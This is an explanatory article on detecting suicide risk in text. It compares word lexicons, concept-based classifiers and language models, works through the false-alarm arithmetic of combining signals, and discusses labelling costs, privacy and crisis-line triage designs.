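The lexicon did slightly better than every language model in the table when it had 4,000 labelled examples per problem, but worse than GPT-4o and Gemini on Reddit data when it had 300. The comparison favours the lexicon because the language models were given no training examples. It also omits the most obvious alternative, an opaque network trained on the same 4,000 examples, and the language models tested are now old. Counting phrases probably works better for recognising a topic than for judging how much danger somebody is in.

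Low and colleagues also tested whether each detector recognised phrases that clinicians had rated as obvious examples of a problem. The lexicon trained on 4,000 conversations recognised 99% of them, as expected, because the phrases came from that lexicon. GPT-4o's 94% is more informative because it shows that a strong model missed about one in 17 of these phrases. Gemma 7B averaged 91% but recognised only half the phrases for the problem it detected worst.

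### What teenagers type on their phones

A word list had a larger lead in a study of teenagers' phones. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) used an app to record what participants typed, with their agreement and, for those under 18, a caregiver's permission. Trained staff labelled 171,468 entries by 22 of the teenagers. Only 749 entries (0.44%) concerned suicide, including jokes about it.

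| | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon adapted to teenagers | 86% | 57% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini, with eight examples in its prompt | 86% | 36% | 0.51 |

The lexicon and GPT-4o mini found the same share of the relevant entries, but we can estimate from the figures that the lexicon raised about 490 false alarms and GPT-4o mini about 1,150.

This doesn't show that word lists are better than language models in general. Two lexicons made for other settings, including the Suicide Risk Lexicon, did worse than GPT-4o mini. Bloom and colleagues had refined the winning lexicon on 12,000 similar entries, which gave it an advantage. They did not train GPT-4o mini on any, and they acknowledge that a fine-tuned model might do better.

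The lexicon's task was also easier than a crisis detector's. Among the entries about suicide in one group of teenagers, only an estimated 14.5% seriously expressed the writer's own active and current suicidal thoughts or behaviour. About 20% were jokes or exaggeration, such as "missed the bus kms" ("kms" means "kill myself"). When GPT-4o mini was used to pick out the serious, current, first-person entries from those the lexicon had flagged, it found 65% of them, and only 34% of its choices were correct.

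### When the gap is small

Predictions based on named signals lose little accuracy when the signals contain most of the relevant information. *ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) reduced intensive care admission notes to answers to 50 questions, such as the patient's age and medical history, and trained language models to predict death from those answers. The best models had AUCs of 0.860 and 0.869, depending on which language model had extracted the answers, compared with 0.889 and 0.882 for models that read the full notes. The smallest models lost about 0.04 in AUC. A language model still makes the final prediction, so an auditor can see which answers it received but not how it combined them.

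In *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022), detectors based on PHQ-9 symptoms were competitive with an unconstrained network on the dataset they were trained on and outperformed it on unfamiliar datasets.

A small accuracy gap between a concept-based classifier and an opaque one can also mean that the opaque model is poor. *AnyBottle* (2026) tests a way of reducing a classifier to a few concepts, using news articles. In one set-up, a classifier using about 94 concepts came within 0.2 percentage points of the opaque model's accuracy of roughly 90%. In another, a classifier using 30 concepts matched the opaque model, but both were only about 70% accurate. A simple probe using 9,710 features reached 88% on the same task.

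Suicide prediction is a similar case. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* (Levy, Levis and colleagues, 2026) used the notes of 27,241 American veterans, 4,584 of whom had died by suicide. Networks that represent the meaning of a whole note did as well as or better than simple word counts in seven of nine comparisons, mostly by small margins. But the best AUC from text alone was 0.644. The study matched each veteran who died with others at the same hospital who had a similar existing risk score, which made the task unusually hard. In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, opaque models using patients' narratives about themselves also reached an AUC of only about 0.74 for suicide risk.

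### When the gap is large

Auditable signals lose more accuracy when the meaning depends on context they leave out. On the Israeli helpline, a model given only phrase counts missed about twice as many suicidal chats as a network given the whole conversation. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that concept bottlenecks often lose accuracy. It proposes training the bottleneck on the outputs of an opaque teacher model, rather than adding a bypass to recover the accuracy. The bottleneck's predictions still depend only on the concepts.

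A detector can also lose performance by including named concepts that it doesn't use. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026) tests a model with a layer of clinical concepts on suicide risk levels. The model scored 0.736, while other models in the paper scored up to 0.80. With all the concepts set to zero, it scored 0.740. The information behind the risk levels must have reached the output by another route, so a reviewer would have learned nothing about the decision from the named concepts. A developer can run this test in an afternoon and should do so before showing the concepts to clinicians.

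### How ten signals multiply false alarms

Suppose a detector checks for ten signals, each with a false-positive rate of 2%, and flags a text if it finds any of them. If the errors are independent, the probability that a safe text triggers none of the ten is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. The detector therefore flags 18% of safe texts, even though each signal looks accurate by itself.

The developer can reduce false alarms by requiring two signals or by making every signal harder to trigger, but both rules miss more people. In the table, each signal has an assumed sensitivity of 80% at a false-positive rate of 2%. The last two columns count only correct marks.

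| Rule | Safe texts flagged | Texts with one signal caught | Texts with two signals caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one signal | 18% | 80% | 96% |
| At least two signals | 1.6% | 0% | 64% |
| Any one signal, with a false-positive rate of 0.2% each | 2% | 51% | 76% |

(The 51% assumes that the detector's values for texts with and without a signal follow two bell curves of equal width.)

Requiring two signals reduces detection most for short, urgent messages. Ruth's message contains five signals, so the detector would still catch more than 99% of messages like hers. It would miss about a third of messages like Tom's, which contain only active ideation and preparation. Somebody who wrote only "I keep thinking about killing myself" would get no response.

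Weights allow finer control. In the invented additive model, no single signal reaches a threshold of 0.3, but active ideation combined with either preparation or passive ideation does. If each of the seven signals had a false-positive rate of 2%, the model would flag fewer than one safe text in 1,000.

A developer can also choose a different threshold for each signal. She might accept more false positives for preparation, where a miss is dangerous, and be stricter about poor sleep, which is common and rarely urgent. In Bloom and colleagues' lexicon, some everyday words count towards a signal only if a word about dying appears in the same entry. They also replaced some ambiguous single words with longer phrases.

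Real errors are rarely independent. A sad song lyric can trigger hopelessness, loneliness and passive ideation at once. Such overlap lowers the total for "any one signal" below 18%, but it also makes the two-signal rule less effective than the table suggests. The developer has to measure the false-alarm rate of the whole rule on ordinary messages, because she can't work it out from the separate rates.

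### What a fixed list misses

The teenagers in the keyboard study wrote "unalive" and "sewer slide" for suicide, and replaced letters with numbers. Young people use some of these terms to avoid moderation software, so they are likely to invent new ones once the software detects the old ones. Bloom and colleagues expect both lexicons and language models to need regular updates. Their lexicon contains only English terms. It also did worse on entries by younger children, with an F1 of 0.40, probably because only 34 of the children's 54,221 entries concerned suicide.

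Low and colleagues expect a large language model to be better than a lexicon at detecting unlisted variants, such as "unworthy" when the lexicon has only "worthless", and to recognise a disguised spelling of "self-harm". Levy and colleagues add that wording that predicts suicide may not fit any category in an existing dictionary.

An opaque model may give such a message a score of 0.70 without marking any signal. The score is still useful if a person then reads the message. An operator could regularly collect texts with high scores and no marked signals and have clinicians look for the reason. They might find a new slang term, a type of crisis missing from the list, or a meaningless pattern such as mentions of the night.

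One version of the PHQ-9 detector adds a trainable "other" symptom to the nine named ones, which serves much the same purpose as a bypass around a concept bottleneck.

### Labels, clinicians and updates

Each added signal requires more labelling, and rare signals require the most to test. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points, a developer needs roughly 250 texts that contain the signal. If a signal were as common as all suicide-related entries together in the keyboard study (0.44%), she would have to label about 57,000 randomly chosen texts to find that many. Preparation is presumably much rarer. Searching for likely examples reduces the labelling, but it tends to find the obvious ones, which makes the detector look better than it is.

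Data scientists at GGzE in Eindhoven wanted to find unreported suicide attempts in clinicians' daily notes. Hummel and colleagues report that software had difficulty with phrases such as "not feeling suicidal" and with standard questions that appeared in every note. Reading and labelling even a small set of notes took three days, which the team did not consider workable in the long run because the algorithm needed retraining every six months. The team recommended adding a box to the new record system for clinicians to tick after a suicide attempt. For a hospital, asking staff to record a fact once may well take less work than extracting it from their notes for years.

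Language models can do some of the preparation. In ClinStructor, a model suggested 20 questions for each of 1,000 notes, software merged them into 50, and the model then answered those 50 for every patient. K and colleagues didn't need clinicians to label each answer for training, but a hospital would still need people to check how often the answers are right.

Labelled examples can also greatly improve accuracy. In *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, a model prompted without examples scored 0.40 at identifying risk factors, compared with 0.64 for a model trained on labelled posts. Buying a model advertised for mental health may not improve accuracy. *Beyond the Flag* cites a test of 127 open models on three artificial mental health tasks, in which versions tuned for mental health, medicine or safety did not reliably outperform the general models they were built from.

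### Quotations are more sensitive than scores

A stolen log reveals more about a person if it contains specific signals as well as a score, whether a hospital, a crisis line or a chatbot company stores it. From Tom's name and the score 0.40, a thief learns only that a program suspected some risk. If the log also contains "active ideation: 'I keep thinking about killing myself'", the thief has Tom's own words about suicide. The score alone could also harm Tom, since an employer who saw a high one might treat him differently.

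Privacy also limits which detector an operator can use. Low and colleagues sent only public Reddit posts to Google's and OpenAI's models and analysed the crisis line's conversations with open models on their own secure computers, so the two columns of their comparison contain different language models. Bloom and colleagues did not fine-tune a model, because sharing it would have risked exposing the teenagers' messages, but they were able to publish their lexicon.

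*Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) proposes running language models for psychiatric decision support on the user's or clinician's own device. This would keep the text away from an outside company, but the quotation would still have to leave the device if a reviewer elsewhere had to see it.

An operator can reduce the risk by showing quotations only to reviewers and deleting them sooner than the scores. It can also store the position of the quoted words in the conversation instead of copying them, but an auditor can no longer check the signal if the user deletes the conversation. Close monitoring may also discourage the disclosures it is meant to detect. Bloom and colleagues warn that teenagers who know about the monitoring may say less or move to a platform with less supervision.

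### Uses for which a score is enough

A single score is enough for ordering a queue if a person reads every message in it soon. Ruth and Tom having the same score matters little if a counsellor reads both messages within ten minutes. If the queue takes two days to clear, or if nobody reads the lower half, the order determines who gets help, and the counsellor needs more information than a score of 0.40.

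A score can also be enough for **monitoring totals**, provided the operator knows the detector's error rates:

estimated share at risk = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The assumed chatbot detector flagged 5.11% of users, with a false-positive rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 80%. The formula gives (0.0511 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 0.15%, which is the correct share. But if the false-positive rate were really 5.1%, the true share would be less than 0.02%. For rare risks, an operator should therefore trust large changes over time more than the estimated level. It would still need signals, or a sample of conversations, to learn why the total changed.

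**Low-stakes prompts** are the third use. At GGzE, the data scientists could measure whether the tone of the daily notes about a patient was getting worse. The clinical experts rejected a proposal to let the algorithm choose which patients should complete the suicide questionnaire, because it was still in development and should not replace an established assessment. They instead accepted a plan in which a worsening tone prompts the clinician to give the questionnaire if the patient hasn't completed one recently. Only about 22% of cases had a recent one. A false alarm leads to an assessment the patient was due to have anyway, so the clinician doesn't need a detailed explanation of the prompt.

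### Combined designs

Operators can use both scores and signals. A crisis service could order its queue by score and show the counsellor the signals and quotations when she opens a message. It could also send any message that signals active ideation, intent or preparation straight to a counsellor, whatever its score. Tom would then reach a counsellor immediately, and so would someone who expressed active ideation but had a score of only 0.12. Ruth would wait her turn, and the counsellor would see that nobody had yet asked Ruth about active suicidal thoughts.

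The list of signals that always reach a person has to be short. If each had a false-positive rate of 2%, three such signals would send about 6% of safe texts to a counsellor. Stricter thresholds could cut this to 0.6%, but under the earlier assumptions each signal's sensitivity would drop from 80% to 51%. A second check might work better. If it removed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the correct ones, it would also cut the share of safe texts sent to about 0.6%, but sensitivity would fall only to 76%. Sword Health's review step came fairly close to this on short prompts, but it removed far fewer false alarms on Reddit posts.

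Bloom and colleagues tried a similar sequence, in which the lexicon flagged entries and GPT-4o mini kept those it judged serious, current and about the writer. They measured how much more often the selected entries came from teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour than from the others. Adding GPT-4o mini to the lexicon raised the odds ratio from 1.33 to 2.70 in one group and from 1.35 to 2.38 in the other. GPT-4o mini made many mistakes on individual entries, so the two steps were better at distinguishing groups of teenagers than at deciding whether a particular message needed a response.

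*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes a system in which a small trained classifier handles most of the explicit cases, which reduces calls to large language models. The system also uses a language model to extract indicators such as intent, distress and metaphor, which a simpler classifier then takes as inputs.

The parts of a combined design have had very different amounts of testing:

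| Part | Where people have tested or used it |
|---|---|
| A classifier triggers a banner | In live use at Ash, with an audit of 20,000 real conversations |
| Certain answers always lead to a consultation | In clinics that use the Columbia screener, where the patient answers the questions directly |
| A lexicon flags messages and a language model reviews them | On stored keyboard entries, after data collection had ended |
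| A worsening tone prompts a questionnaire | Accepted at GGzE, but not yet in clinical use |
| The higher of two risk levels decides | On 233 prepared examples for Anian |

The Columbia screener is the closest precedent for a rule that sends certain signals to a person whatever the score, but a text detector would need its own test. A service could test such a rule safely by running it in the background for a few months while counsellors read the queue as usual. The service could then count how many people the rule would have moved up the queue and how many of them needed urgent help, and estimate how much extra reading counsellors would have done.
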